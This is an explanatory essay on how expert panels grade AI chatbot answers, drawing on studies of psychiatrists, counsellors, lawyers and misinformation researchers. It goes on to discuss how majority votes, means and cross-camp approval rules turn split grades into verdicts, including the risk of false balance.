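Physicians' politics vary widely by specialty. Margot Sanger-Katz (2016) reported in the New York Times, using data from Hersh and Goldenberg, that among physicians registered with a major party, about three-quarters of psychiatrists were Democrats and about two-thirds of surgeons were Republicans. A physician panel grading answers about gender medicine would therefore probably have a Democratic majority if the organiser recruited psychiatrists and a Republican majority if the organiser recruited surgeons.

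Party is also only a rough guide to views on a particular question. Among the 158 researchers in the immigration experiment, nearly half strongly favoured relaxing immigration laws, and only 7.7 percent chose 1 or 2 on the scale, which meant they favoured tougher laws. None chose 0, the toughest option. Some may have hidden restrictive views because they knew the organisers would see their answers. Borjas and Breznau warned in City Journal that a scientific consensus can be biased.

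A panel dominated by one party won't necessarily favor that party's views, as the judges' agreement about statutes suggests, but its makeup makes a political split hard to detect. A panel of 20 psychologists drawn in the proportions above would contain about one Republican. If she graded answers on voter ID differently from the other 19, an evaluator could not tell whether this was because of her party, her training or a tendency to grade strictly.

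## Do experts with different training grade the same answer differently?

Experts can grade the same answer differently even when they share a profession and the question has nothing to do with party politics. Recent studies of AI systems found such disagreement among psychiatrists, among counsellors and among lawyers. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what a good answer should do, and partly because of how they have to record their judgments on the rubric. Evidence on differences between disciplines comes mostly from surveys of researchers' beliefs, which found wide gaps on some questions and hardly any on others.

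### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists grade 360 AI answers about mental health. The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of people with problems such as depression, psychosis or ADHD, and gave 90 of them to each of four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2). The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. Each then scored every answer alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

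Their agreement was poor on all eight. The ICC for a single grader, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves, ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" (how clearly a chatbot explains its limits and when to see a professional) to 0.295 for active listening. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The psychiatrists disagreed less than these figures suggest. On average, a score was about half a point from the three graders' mean. Most answers also scored fairly well, and when answers are similar in quality, even small differences between graders produce a low ICC.

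The psychiatrists disagreed more on some subjects than on others. The average distance from the mean was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for answers about self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where a bad answer could lead to a death, though they disagreed just as much about hallucination answers as about suicide answers. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only 0.14 of a point, with 36 answers on each subject.

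Disagreement among the graders also varied by chatbot. GPT-5's answers produced the widest disagreement about boundaries, and Grok-4's produced the widest about empathy. The level of agreement measured for one chatbot may therefore not apply to another.

### Three ideas of a good answer

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the grading. Grader A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and tended to pass it if not. Grader B cared most about whether the answer would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. Grader C wanted answers to allow for the user's culture and circumstances, and to state plainly that the user was talking to an AI.

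The average scores partly match these descriptions:

| Factor (5 is always best) | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

One of the study's prompts begins, "I've been drinking more often and these hangovers are lasting way longer". The user adds that it is affecting his work and that his wife wants him to cut back. Suppose a chatbot replies with a plan for drinking less and advises him to see a doctor if he can't keep to it, but doesn't mention that it is an AI. (This reply is invented.)

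Grader A would probably give the answer a 4 for boundaries, because A told the interviewers that an answer is fine if it suggests professional help and doesn't claim to be therapy. Grader C would probably give it a 2, because C reserved high scores for answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI. Grader B might care less about the disclaimer than about whether a man who already feels criticised at home would read a list of instructions and close the chat.

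Grader C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 (92 percent) of the 360 answers. Among the 170 answers that Grader A gave a 4, C gave a 2 to 163 (96 percent). The two rates are close, so the second mostly reflects C's general strictness on this factor.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. They argue that further discussion would either make the graders conform or force one of them to abandon a defensible view. The boundaries scores are their best evidence, but the rubric may have caused some of that disagreement. A score of 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 is for one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but doesn't mention being an AI fits neither description. Grader C could reasonably give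 it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and Grader A could give it a 4 for the referral.

A better rubric would ask separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the evaluator would then know what they disagreed about.

The harm scores fit the interviews less well. The rubric gives a 5 to answers with no foreseeable harm, so Grader C's scores mean that C rated the answers safer than the other graders did. Jafari and colleagues instead describe C as finding the answers more harmful, as well as less adequate. C was strict about empathy and disclaimers but lenient about harm, which is hard to explain as general strictness.

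The researchers also read too much into a negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries, −0.203. Alpha was slightly negative for three other factors too, but boundaries was the only one of the four whose margin of error excluded zero. They take the negative value to mean that when one grader scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But one strict grader can also make alpha negative. If graders A and B gave every answer a 4 and grader C gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no grader had ranked any answer above another. The ICC for the same scores was slightly positive, which suggests that the three psychiatrists tended very weakly to rank the answers in the same order.

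Graders who score each factor separately may not judge each one separately. Grader B's empathy and boundaries scores had a correlation of 0.90, so B may have formed one impression of each answer and used it for both scores. The correlation was 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, but C's boundaries scores varied too little to correlate much with any other score.

Because only one person represented each outlook, the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from that person's grading habits. Grader A may simply be a generous marker who gave a sensible reason when interviewed. Each psychiatrist graded each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would repeat their own grades. All three trained in the United States, and the prompts came from researchers rather than patients. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof", meaning that disagreement this large can occur, and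 ask others to repeat the study with more panels.

All three graders were psychiatrists, so the study is evidence of differences within a discipline. An organiser who recruits one psychiatrist for a panel could get quite different verdicts on disclaimers depending on which one accepts.

### Counsellors grading whole conversations

A Japanese study with longer texts and more graders found similarly low agreement. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to score 18 complete counselling sessions in which AI models played both counsellor and client. Each session received eight to ten sets of scores on five measures.

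The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the measures, including empathy, for which Jafari and colleagues found 0.20. The American psychiatrists had a 90-minute joint practice session, and the Japanese experts had none. Comparing the ICCs is a poor way to judge whether the practice made a difference, because the two studies used different rubrics and texts, and an ICC depends on how much the texts vary in quality.

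The fifth measure, how well the counsellor responded when a client argued against changing, had an ICC of 0.03, so one expert's score carried almost no information about the session. The simulated clients hardly ever argued against changing, and experts described them as compliant and repetitive, rating their naturalness at 4.65 out of 10. The experts had to score a skill that the counsellor had little occasion to use, and presumably each guessed differently. A rubric for political answers can create the same problem if graders must score whether a reply "presents the strongest opposing argument" to a factual question such as when the polls close.

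Although agreement between individual experts was low, the group could still tell good sessions from bad ones. The experts' average overall score was 2.39 for sessions in which GPT-4-turbo had only a minimal instruction and 3.22 for those in which it had a structured procedure to follow.

The panel also drew on a wider range of professions than the American one. Eight of its members were clinical or certified psychologists, and the others included two doctors, one pharmacist, and several nurses, occupational therapists, social workers and career counsellors. Differences in training may account for some of the disagreement, but the panel had too few doctors and pharmacists for Kiuchi and colleagues to compare the professions reliably.

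### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Graders who give different scores may still agree on which of two answers is better. In the drinking example, A and C could disagree on the score for every reply and still prefer the same one.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, using 51 practising lawyers as graders. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview, and was instructed to make each response excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored one response of each quality against a detailed rubric or compared the responses in pairs. The researchers measured how often the lawyers put the responses in the intended order.

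| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons that favoured the higher-quality response | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time for each judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A random choice would favour the better response half the time, so the rubric scores did little better than chance. The correlations look much further apart than the percentages because pooling magnifies a small advantage. Each pair of quality levels on each task had about 17 pairwise choices. If the choices are independent and each has a 66.9 percent chance of being right, a majority of 17 will be right about 93 percent of the time. At 54.2 percent, the majority will be right only about 64 percent of the time.

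The rubrics failed partly because their criteria did not distinguish between the responses. When Yang and colleagues compared two responses on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning a deadline, a memo that also explains the consequences of missing it gets the same point as one that only mentions it.

Length may explain part of this result, because the better responses were usually longer and people may prefer longer texts whether or not they are better. To test this, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality responses to reverse which response in each pair was longer, and asked lawyers to compare 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66 percent of the above-chance preference for better responses was associated with length. If that share applied to all the pairwise choices, removing it would leave a success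 rate of about 56 percent, close to the rubric's 54.2 percent. However, longer legal work is often better because it covers more exceptions, so removing the whole effect of length would probably also remove some of the effect of quality.

The correlation of 0.908 measures whether the lawyers recovered an order that the researchers had created through prompts, not how often the lawyers agreed with each other. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches must have occurred because the lawyers read different versions of the responses, but even in this easier format they often disagreed.

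GPT-5.4 graded the same work and, like the lawyers, did better with pairs than with the rubric. Its rankings matched the lawyers' only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.375 for pairwise choices and 0.200 for rubric scores.

These studies suggest that the grading format creates a substantial part of the disagreement between experts, though none of them shows how much. When graders choose the better of two answers, differences in strictness don't affect the result, because harsh and generous graders both have to pick one. Graders also don't have to decide which of two badly worded levels an answer fits.

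Pairwise choices would not settle the psychiatrists' disagreement about disclaimers. Given a warm reply without a disclaimer and a formal reply with one, Grader B would probably choose the warm reply and Grader C the formal one. Pairwise choices would also not record the graders' reasons. On a question such as voter ID, an organiser who sees only that a grader preferred the first answer can't tell whether it had better evidence or a conclusion the grader agreed with. To find out how much of the psychiatrists' disagreement would remain in a different format, researchers would have to have the same psychiatrists grade the same answers in both formats.

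### Psychologists and political scientists on misinformation

Academic disciplines differ in their methods and definitions as well as their subjects. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023) asked 150 academics who study misinformation what counts as misinformation, why people believe it and what effects it has. The survey did not ask them to grade answers, but people put many of its questions to chatbots.

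The disciplines disagreed most about what to call misinformation and about the effect it had on one election:

| Statement | Psychologists who agreed | Political scientists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda is misinformation | 72% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan headlines are misinformation | 64% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines are misinformation | 54% | 22% |
| Misinformation played a decisive role in the 2016 US election | 54% | 14% |

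Researchers' definitions of misinformation also differed by method. Among those who used qualitative methods, such as interviews, 57 percent chose a definition under which misinformation spreads unintentionally, compared with 30 percent of those who used quantitative methods. Under this narrower definition, a politician who knowingly lies is not spreading misinformation, so experts could disagree about whether a chatbot that calls the lie misinformation is using the word correctly.

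Altay and colleagues found little difference between disciplines, by contrast, on why people believe and share misinformation. Among the experts, 93 percent considered partisanship a key reason for believing it and 96 percent a key reason for sharing it. So the same panel could grade an answer about why people believe misinformation consistently but disagree over an answer about how common it is, because the second depends on what counts as misinformation.

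Some of these differences may come from understanding the same term differently. A psychologist may take "hyperpartisan headlines" to mean invented stories, while a political scientist may take it to mean true stories with a heavy slant. A rubric can deal with this by defining the term, but a definition can't settle whether misinformation decided the 2016 election, because that disagreement is about cause and effect. To say that it did, one needs to know how many voters saw the misinformation, how many changed their vote because of it, and whether there were enough of them in the closest states.

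Political scientists study voting, so their scepticism probably deserves more weight on this question than the psychologists' belief. Across the whole sample, 40 percent agreed with the statement and 39 percent disagreed. An AI answer reporting that misinformation experts are evenly divided would be accurate, but it would leave out that most of the political scientists rejected the statement. If an organiser recruited a panel of "misinformation experts" to grade this answer, the verdict would depend on how many people from each discipline agreed to join.

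Discipline is still only a rough guide to what an individual thinks. Based on the published percentages, there is a 43 percent chance that a randomly chosen psychologist and political scientist would take opposite sides on the 2016 question, compared with 28 percent for two psychologists and 20 percent for two political scientists. In the remaining cases, they would agree or at least one would be undecided. Mixing the disciplines makes a split more likely, but a panel from one field would often split too.

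The percentages are also imprecise. The chart scales in *Visualizing differences across disciplines*, an appendix to the survey, suggest that only about 20 respondents were political scientists, so each would account for about five percentage points. The researchers found many participants through other participants' recommendations, and most worked in richer countries. Altay and colleagues tested whether different definitions explained the disagreement between disciplines, but the result was inconclusive, and they warn against drawing conclusions about the cause. Training may matter, but the disciplines may also differ in their members' politics or nationality.

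### Economists and philosophers who accept the same number

Experts from different fields can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons, and a grade may not show this. The clearest example is climate policy, where much depends on the social discount rate, the rate at which a government reduces the value of future costs and benefits. At 2 percent a year, $100 of climate damage a century from now counts as about $14 today, compared with about $2 at 4 percent, so preventing the damage seems worth much less at the higher rate.

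Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed experts on the question and found that more than three-quarters considered a discount rate of 2 percent acceptable, though they disagreed about how to calculate it. Some of the same researchers then put the question to 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2023) report in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* that the philosophers, as a group, also strongly supported 2 percent. When the researchers entered the two groups' views into an economic model of the climate, both sets of views led to policies in line with the United Nations' targets. But the groups differed in important ways over how climate policy should account for the ethics of welfare across generations.

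A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, shows how people with different ethical views can arrive at the same rate:

discount rate = pure time preference + (weight on income differences × growth rate)

Pure time preference is how much less a person's welfare counts merely because that person lives later. The weight on income differences reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer. Suppose incomes grow by 2 percent a year. One expert thinks future welfare should count for 1 percent less each year and puts a weight of 0.5 on income differences, which gives a discount rate of 1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2 percent. Another thinks all generations count equally but puts a weight of 1 on income differences, which gives 0 + (1 × 2) = 2 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and neither expert represents a whole discipline.

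Both experts would give full marks to a chatbot that says 2 percent is a reasonable discount rate. If it added that we should discount the future because future people matter less to us, the expert who counts all generations equally would consider this a serious moral error, while the other would find it incomplete but acceptable. They would also disagree about the rate itself if incomes stopped growing, because the formula would then give zero for the expert who counts all generations equally and 1 percent for the other.

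A panel that agrees on short answers may therefore disagree on longer ones that give reasons. Philosophers in general might also agree with economists less than philosophers who specialise in discounting do, since the specialists have presumably read a lot of economics.

### A made-up answer on school closures

The answer and grades in the following example are invented. A user asks a chatbot whether closing American schools in spring 2020 was worth it. The chatbot replies: "Yes. The closures slowed the spread of COVID-19 and saved lives, although many pupils fell behind. State governors had the legal power to order them."

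An economist, a public-health researcher and a lawyer grade each claim in an AI's reply from 1 to 5. All three vote for the same party and have read the same rubric for judging whether the reply is accurate and suitably cautious.

| Claim | Economist | Public-health researcher | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closures slowed the virus and saved lives | 2. Schools closed at about the same time as shops and offices, so it is hard to isolate their effect | 4. This fits what we know about how respiratory viruses spread, and officials couldn't wait for better studies | 3. A claim this firm needs a source |
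| Many pupils fell behind | 2. The reply gives no idea of how much they lost or what it will cost them in later earnings | 3. It should also mention isolation and missed school meals | 4. Accurate as far as it goes |
| Governors had the legal power | 4. Sounds right | 4. Sounds right | 2. This depends on the state, and on whether the order came from the governor, a health officer or a school board |

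The lawyer is the only panelist who knows the subject of the legal claim, but her two colleagues outvote her. They gave the claim a 4 because they saw nothing wrong with it. If she showed them two states' statutes, they would probably lower their scores within minutes. On a panel whose members grade separately and never discuss their scores, she couldn't do this, and the two uninformed scores would outweigh hers.

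The economist and the public-health researcher could keep discussing the effects of school closures without agreeing, because they apply different standards of evidence. Both know that few good studies existed at the time. The economist won't accept a causal claim without a comparison that separates the closures from everything else that changed that month. The public-health researcher is used to decisions that can't wait for such a comparison, and accepts a well-understood mechanism as a reason to act. Each standard suits their field's usual work.

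The economist and the public-health researcher would grade more alike if the rubric specified which question the chatbot should answer. If they had to judge the closures by what officials knew in March 2020, the economist might accept that acting on a plausible mechanism was sensible. If they had to judge by what researchers have learned since, the public-health researcher would want to see the later studies too. But whoever wrote the rubric would then be favouring one kind of answer, since a decision can be reasonable when officials make it and still turn out badly.

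The three graders scored every claim except the word "Yes". To judge that, they would have to decide how many months of a child's education are worth giving up to lower an older person's risk of death, and their training doesn't cover that.

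## What does a panel's verdict mean when its members split?

The economist, the public-health researcher and the lawyer disagreed about the school-closure answer, but whoever hired them would probably still want one grade. An aggregation rule, such as a mean or a majority vote, combines the separate grades into a verdict. A reader could take that verdict as evidence of whether the answer is true, as a compromise between the graders' views, or as a report of what these particular people think. If graders from opposing camps all approve, a reader could also take the verdict as a finding that holds whichever camp one trusts. These interpretations depend on different assumptions, and a split panel makes all of them harder to defend.

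### A majority as evidence of the truth

The French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that explains when a majority is likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two conditions. All voters must be equally reliable and right more than half the time. They must also be independent, so that learning that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (if that number is odd) and approaches 100 percent.

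Suppose nine graders vote on whether a chatbot has correctly described how a voter ID law affected turnout, and each is right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(5 or more of 9 right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

There are C(9, k) ways to choose which k of the nine graders are right. The panel gets 90 percent of its verdicts right, although no member gets more than 70 percent right.

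Now suppose the panel consists of two blocs, one of five graders and one of four, and the members of each bloc vote together because they trust the same studies. Each bloc is right 70 percent of the time. The larger bloc decides every verdict, so the panel is also right 70 percent of the time.

The same vote count also means different things on the two panels. The table gives the chance that the majority is right, assuming that half of all answers are accurate, graders judge accurate and inaccurate answers equally well, and the two blocs are independent.

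| Vote | Nine independent graders | Two blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | Over 99.9% | 84% |
| 5–4 | 70% | 50% |

Suppose a panel votes as two blocs, each independently right 70 percent of the time. When the vote is unanimous, either both blocs are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so the verdict is right 84 percent of the time (0.49 / 0.58). When the blocs disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a five-to-four verdict is right half the time.

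Keeping graders apart doesn't make them independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes can still be correlated because they share evidence, concepts and methods. If the best-known turnout study has a coding error, nine graders who rely on it can all make the same mistake even if they work separately.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence condition. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Suppose the standard evidence misleads people on one question in five, and each grader is right 20 percent of the time on those questions and 82.5 percent on the rest, for an average of 70 percent. The majority verdict of a panel of nine would be right about 80 percent of the time, and so would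 that of a panel of 9,000, because most graders would get the misleading questions wrong.

Condorcet's theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer. The question of how much an ID law changes turnout has one, even if nobody knows it. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to how much space a chatbot should give to public confidence in elections. If there isn't, a larger majority shows only that more panelists hold the view.

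### How a layperson can choose between experts

Someone who reads that a panel split five to four on a question about voter turnout usually can't check the studies herself. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether she can still have good reasons to trust one side. He suggests looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, biases and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each side.

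Goldman warns against merely counting experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a follower's agreement is no additional reason to believe the guru. A second expert's agreement is additional evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. She can meet this condition without working alone, for example by hearing his reasons and looking for flaws he missed before she is persuaded.

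Arguments can help even a reader who can't assess the evidence in them. If one expert rebuts every objection and her opponent repeatedly fails to, Goldman thinks this is some indication that she knows more, although a well-coached speaker can create the same impression. Readers can't use this test if the panel publishes scores without reasons.

A bias that comes from an expert's interests is often much easier for an outsider to notice than one shared by a whole discipline. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

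Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson has about which expert to trust. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction came true. A panel organiser could ask graders to forecast turnout in states that are about to change their voter ID laws. A good record would be a reason to trust a grader about turnout, but not about whether ballot access matters more than ballot security, because no later event will settle that.

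### When neither side seems more reliable

Often neither the reader nor the graders have such a reason to prefer one side. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, considers two friends who have always been equally good at dividing restaurant bills in their heads. One evening, one calculates that each diner owes $43 and the other gets $45. Neither is unusually tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each friend should now consider the two figures about equally likely to be correct.

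The philosopher Adam Elga also argues for giving an equal's judgment the same weight as one's own. If a grader were entitled to favour her own verdict whenever she disagreed with an equally good colleague, then after a hundred disagreements she could conclude that she was the better grader without having checked a single answer. An organiser who rates graders by how often they match the majority makes a similar mistake. On the panel with two blocs, the five graders in the larger bloc match the majority every time and the four in the smaller bloc match it only 58 percent of the time, though both blocs are equally accurate.

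Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that what matters is who judged the evidence correctly, so a grader who got it right need not reconsider just because a colleague got it wrong. Christensen replies with the example of a diner who calculates each person's share of the bill as $43, then learns that 17 excellent calculators at the table all got $45. He argues that the diner would be irrational to stay just as confident, even if $43 turned out to be correct, because he had strong evidence that he had made a mistake.

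Political disagreements are harder to treat this way. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion. If she sets those questions aside, she has too little left to judge Beth's reliability. Elga concludes that Ann doesn't have to give up her view.

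When a Democrat and a Republican on a grading panel disagree about whether voter ID laws protect democracy, they may be in Ann and Beth's position, and both could reasonably keep their views. When they disagree about what a turnout study found, they are more like the friends with the restaurant bill, and both should become less confident.

### A mean as a compromise

An organiser who averages a 1 and a 5 reports a 3, a grade that no panel member gave. The two friends, by contrast, don't have to conclude that each diner owes $44, since neither of them calculated that figure.

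| Answer | Grades | Mean | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | Find out what two graders objected to and why the others didn't mind |
| Y | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | Fix the weaknesses that everyone noticed |

The median is also 3 for both answers. Answer Y may be accurate but vague. Answer X may be excellent but reach a conclusion two graders disliked, or it may contain a serious error that only two graders knew enough to spot, as the lawyer did with the claim about governors' powers. The developer should correct Answer X only if it contains such an error.

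A mean is a reasonable compromise when graders disagree about an amount. If one wants an answer to spend 100 words on an argument and another wants 200, both might accept 150. But averaging the graders' scores for answer X doesn't change the answer, so the developer still has one that two of them failed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of disagreement notes that a dispute about what to do still requires a choice. A developer can remain undecided about which graders are right, but the chatbot has to give users some reply, even if it is a refusal.

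### What an AI judge learns from the mean

Engineers commonly train a model to predict scores by penalising the square of its error. If an AI judge predicts a score of x for answer X, its total penalty against the four grades is:

2(x − 1)² + 2(x − 5)²

This is smallest when x = 3. The best prediction for answer Y is also 3, so the judge learns to give both answers the same score. A developer who uses the judge to train a chatbot then can't tell an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides the panel. Training on majority verdicts has a different drawback, because the judge learns the preferences of whichever camp has more members.

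Forum AI acknowledges that where experts disagree, its judges' verdict may be only "one defensible position among several". Jafari and colleagues, who studied the three psychiatrists, go further and use the term "contested signal" for the disagreement that averaging removes.

An AI judge can closely match a panel's average even when the panel's members often disagree. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared AI judges with two experts on three qualities of emotional-support replies. On the hardest quality, the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.40, but the judges' agreement with the experts' average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 across the three. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the judges outperformed the experts, since an average is easier to match than one person's scores.

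AI judges also tend to do better on items that people agree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. The researchers then compared an AI judge with the most common human label. On a rating scale, the judge's agreement score rose only slightly, from 0.34 where two people had chosen that label to 0.38 where three or four had, while agreement among the people themselves rose from 0.47 to 0.69. The paper nevertheless describes the judge's performance as heavily correlated with human agreement.

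The usual ways of checking an AI judge assume that each answer has one correct grade, so they can select a worse judge when several grades could be correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studied tasks of this kind. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one researchers selected after allowing for more than one correct rating.

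An engineer could instead train a judge to predict the whole spread of grades, such as two 1s and two 5s for answer X. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes earlier attempts to do this with language models. But according to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), Ni and colleagues found that the models generally struggle to predict human disagreement, so for now an evaluator who wants to know which answers divide experts should ask the experts.

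### A verdict as a report on this panel

The safest interpretation of a six-to-three vote is that six of these nine people approved the answer. Generalising even to similar experts is risky. If the organiser had drawn the nine at random from a large profession, the 95 percent confidence interval for the profession's approval rate would be 30 to 93 percent. Most organisers instead invite people they know of, which adds uncertainty that no formula can calculate.

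*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares AI judges with each group of human graders separately to test whether the choice of graders changes the result. It finds large disagreement between the groups on individual items, which a ranking of only a few systems can hide. For instance, two panels might rank four chatbots in the same order but disagree about hundreds of their answers. Someone choosing a chatbot could rely on either panel, but a developer deciding whether one answer is biased might get a different verdict from each.

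Reading the verdict as information about the panel makes the most sense for questions about values. Knowing that six graders thought an answer gave too little space to public confidence is useful if the reader also knows their politics and professions. A headline such as "Experts find chatbot biased" leaves out that information, so readers may take the vote as a finding about the chatbot.

### When both camps approve

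If a verdict requires approval from opposing camps, it no longer depends on which camp has more members. The bridging systems behind Community Notes use a similar idea. Approval from both camps might show that an answer is accurate, or only that nobody objects to it.

Under Goldman's test for a second opinion, the other camp's approval is evidence of accuracy only if that camp would have been less likely to approve an inaccurate answer. Panelists from both parties would probably approve "Voter ID laws are controversial, and people feel strongly about them", but their agreement would be almost no evidence that the chatbot understood the research.

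Agreement is much more informative when one camp would rather the claim were false. In this invented example, graders assess claims that Democrats welcome and Republicans don't, such as a claim that voter impersonation is rare:

| | Democrats approve | Republicans approve | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Inaccurate claims | 80% | 5% | 4% |

The last column assumes that, once we know whether a claim is accurate, one camp's vote doesn't help predict the other's. Out of 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate claims, both camps would approve 38 accurate ones and 4 inaccurate ones, so a claim that both approve has a 90 percent chance of being accurate. Nearly all of the evidence for its accuracy comes from the Republicans' approval, because they didn't want to hear the claim. For a claim that Republicans welcome, nearly all of the evidence would come from the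 Democrats' approval.

However, 62 of the 100 accurate claims would fail. Of the claims that failed, 39 percent would be accurate, compared with 50 percent before anyone voted. On these numbers, approval from both camps is a good reason to believe a claim, but the lack of it is only a weak reason to doubt one.

### When one camp is wrong

Because of this asymmetry, requiring both camps' consent can produce false balance, which is the most serious objection to the requirement. Goldman says a layperson should not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists are more numerous. Suppose a panel with equal numbers from each group grades the answer "Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor". The creationists reject it. They might accept "Many scientists think humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, while others see evidence of separate design", and some biologists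 might let that pass because it is literally true. Requiring both groups' approval would then favor the second answer, even though it is less informative and more misleading.

This can happen even when every panel member is honest. Adding more members from each group won't help, because they would disagree in the same way. The rule treats the groups equally, but only the group that is right has its accurate answers rejected. The group that refuses most often also gets the most concessions. A developer who trains a chatbot on the verdicts will teach it to hedge wherever one side is stubborn.

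Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that chatbots presenting every side can produce false balance too, which they call "both-sidesism". They also note that information quality may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that tries to be neutral may have to include worse information.

An organiser could avoid the problem on human evolution by leaving creationists off the panel, and she would plainly be right to. But she can do this only because she already knows they are wrong. On many questions about turnout or the minimum wage, she would be convening the panel to find out which camp is wrong.

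### Grading facts and values separately

A defender of cross-camp panels can reply that the organiser should require both camps' approval only for an answer's framing, which involves values, and have specialists check its facts against the evidence. This works well for an answer that gives a turnout figure in one sentence and an opinion in the next. It is harder to apply when a single sentence mixes fact and opinion, as in this invented example: "Strict ID laws disenfranchise thousands of eligible voters to stop a crime that almost never happens."

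| Phrase | What evidence can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "disenfranchise thousands of eligible voters" | How many eligible people did not vote because they lacked an accepted document | Whether someone who could have obtained a free ID card has been denied the vote |
| "almost never happens" | How many cases of impersonation officials have found, and how hard they looked | How rare fraud must be before a state can ignore it |

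If graders score the two columns separately, they prevent Republicans from rejecting an accurate count of affected voters and Democrats from insisting on the word "disenfranchise". The panel's disagreement about the word would no longer lower the grade for the count. The chatbot could then report how many people the law kept from voting and how many cases of impersonation officials had found.

But presenting those two numbers together suggests that the choice is between lost votes and stolen ones. A Republican might want the answer to include public confidence in elections, a Democrat might want it to include the history of states using paperwork to keep Black citizens from voting, and both additions could be accurate.

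Values also affect how much evidence a grader demands. Officials can count only the voter impersonation they detect, so calling it "rare" involves some inference. A grader who is more worried about missing real fraud will want stronger evidence before accepting "rare" than one who is more worried about turning away eligible voters.

Someone also has to decide whether each disagreement is about facts or values, and a camp that is losing on the evidence has a reason to say it is about values. The false-balance objection is therefore strong enough to rule out letting either camp veto the count of voters, but it is a much weaker objection to asking both camps whether "disenfranchise" is a fair word for what happened to those voters.

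### Is a neutral answer possible?

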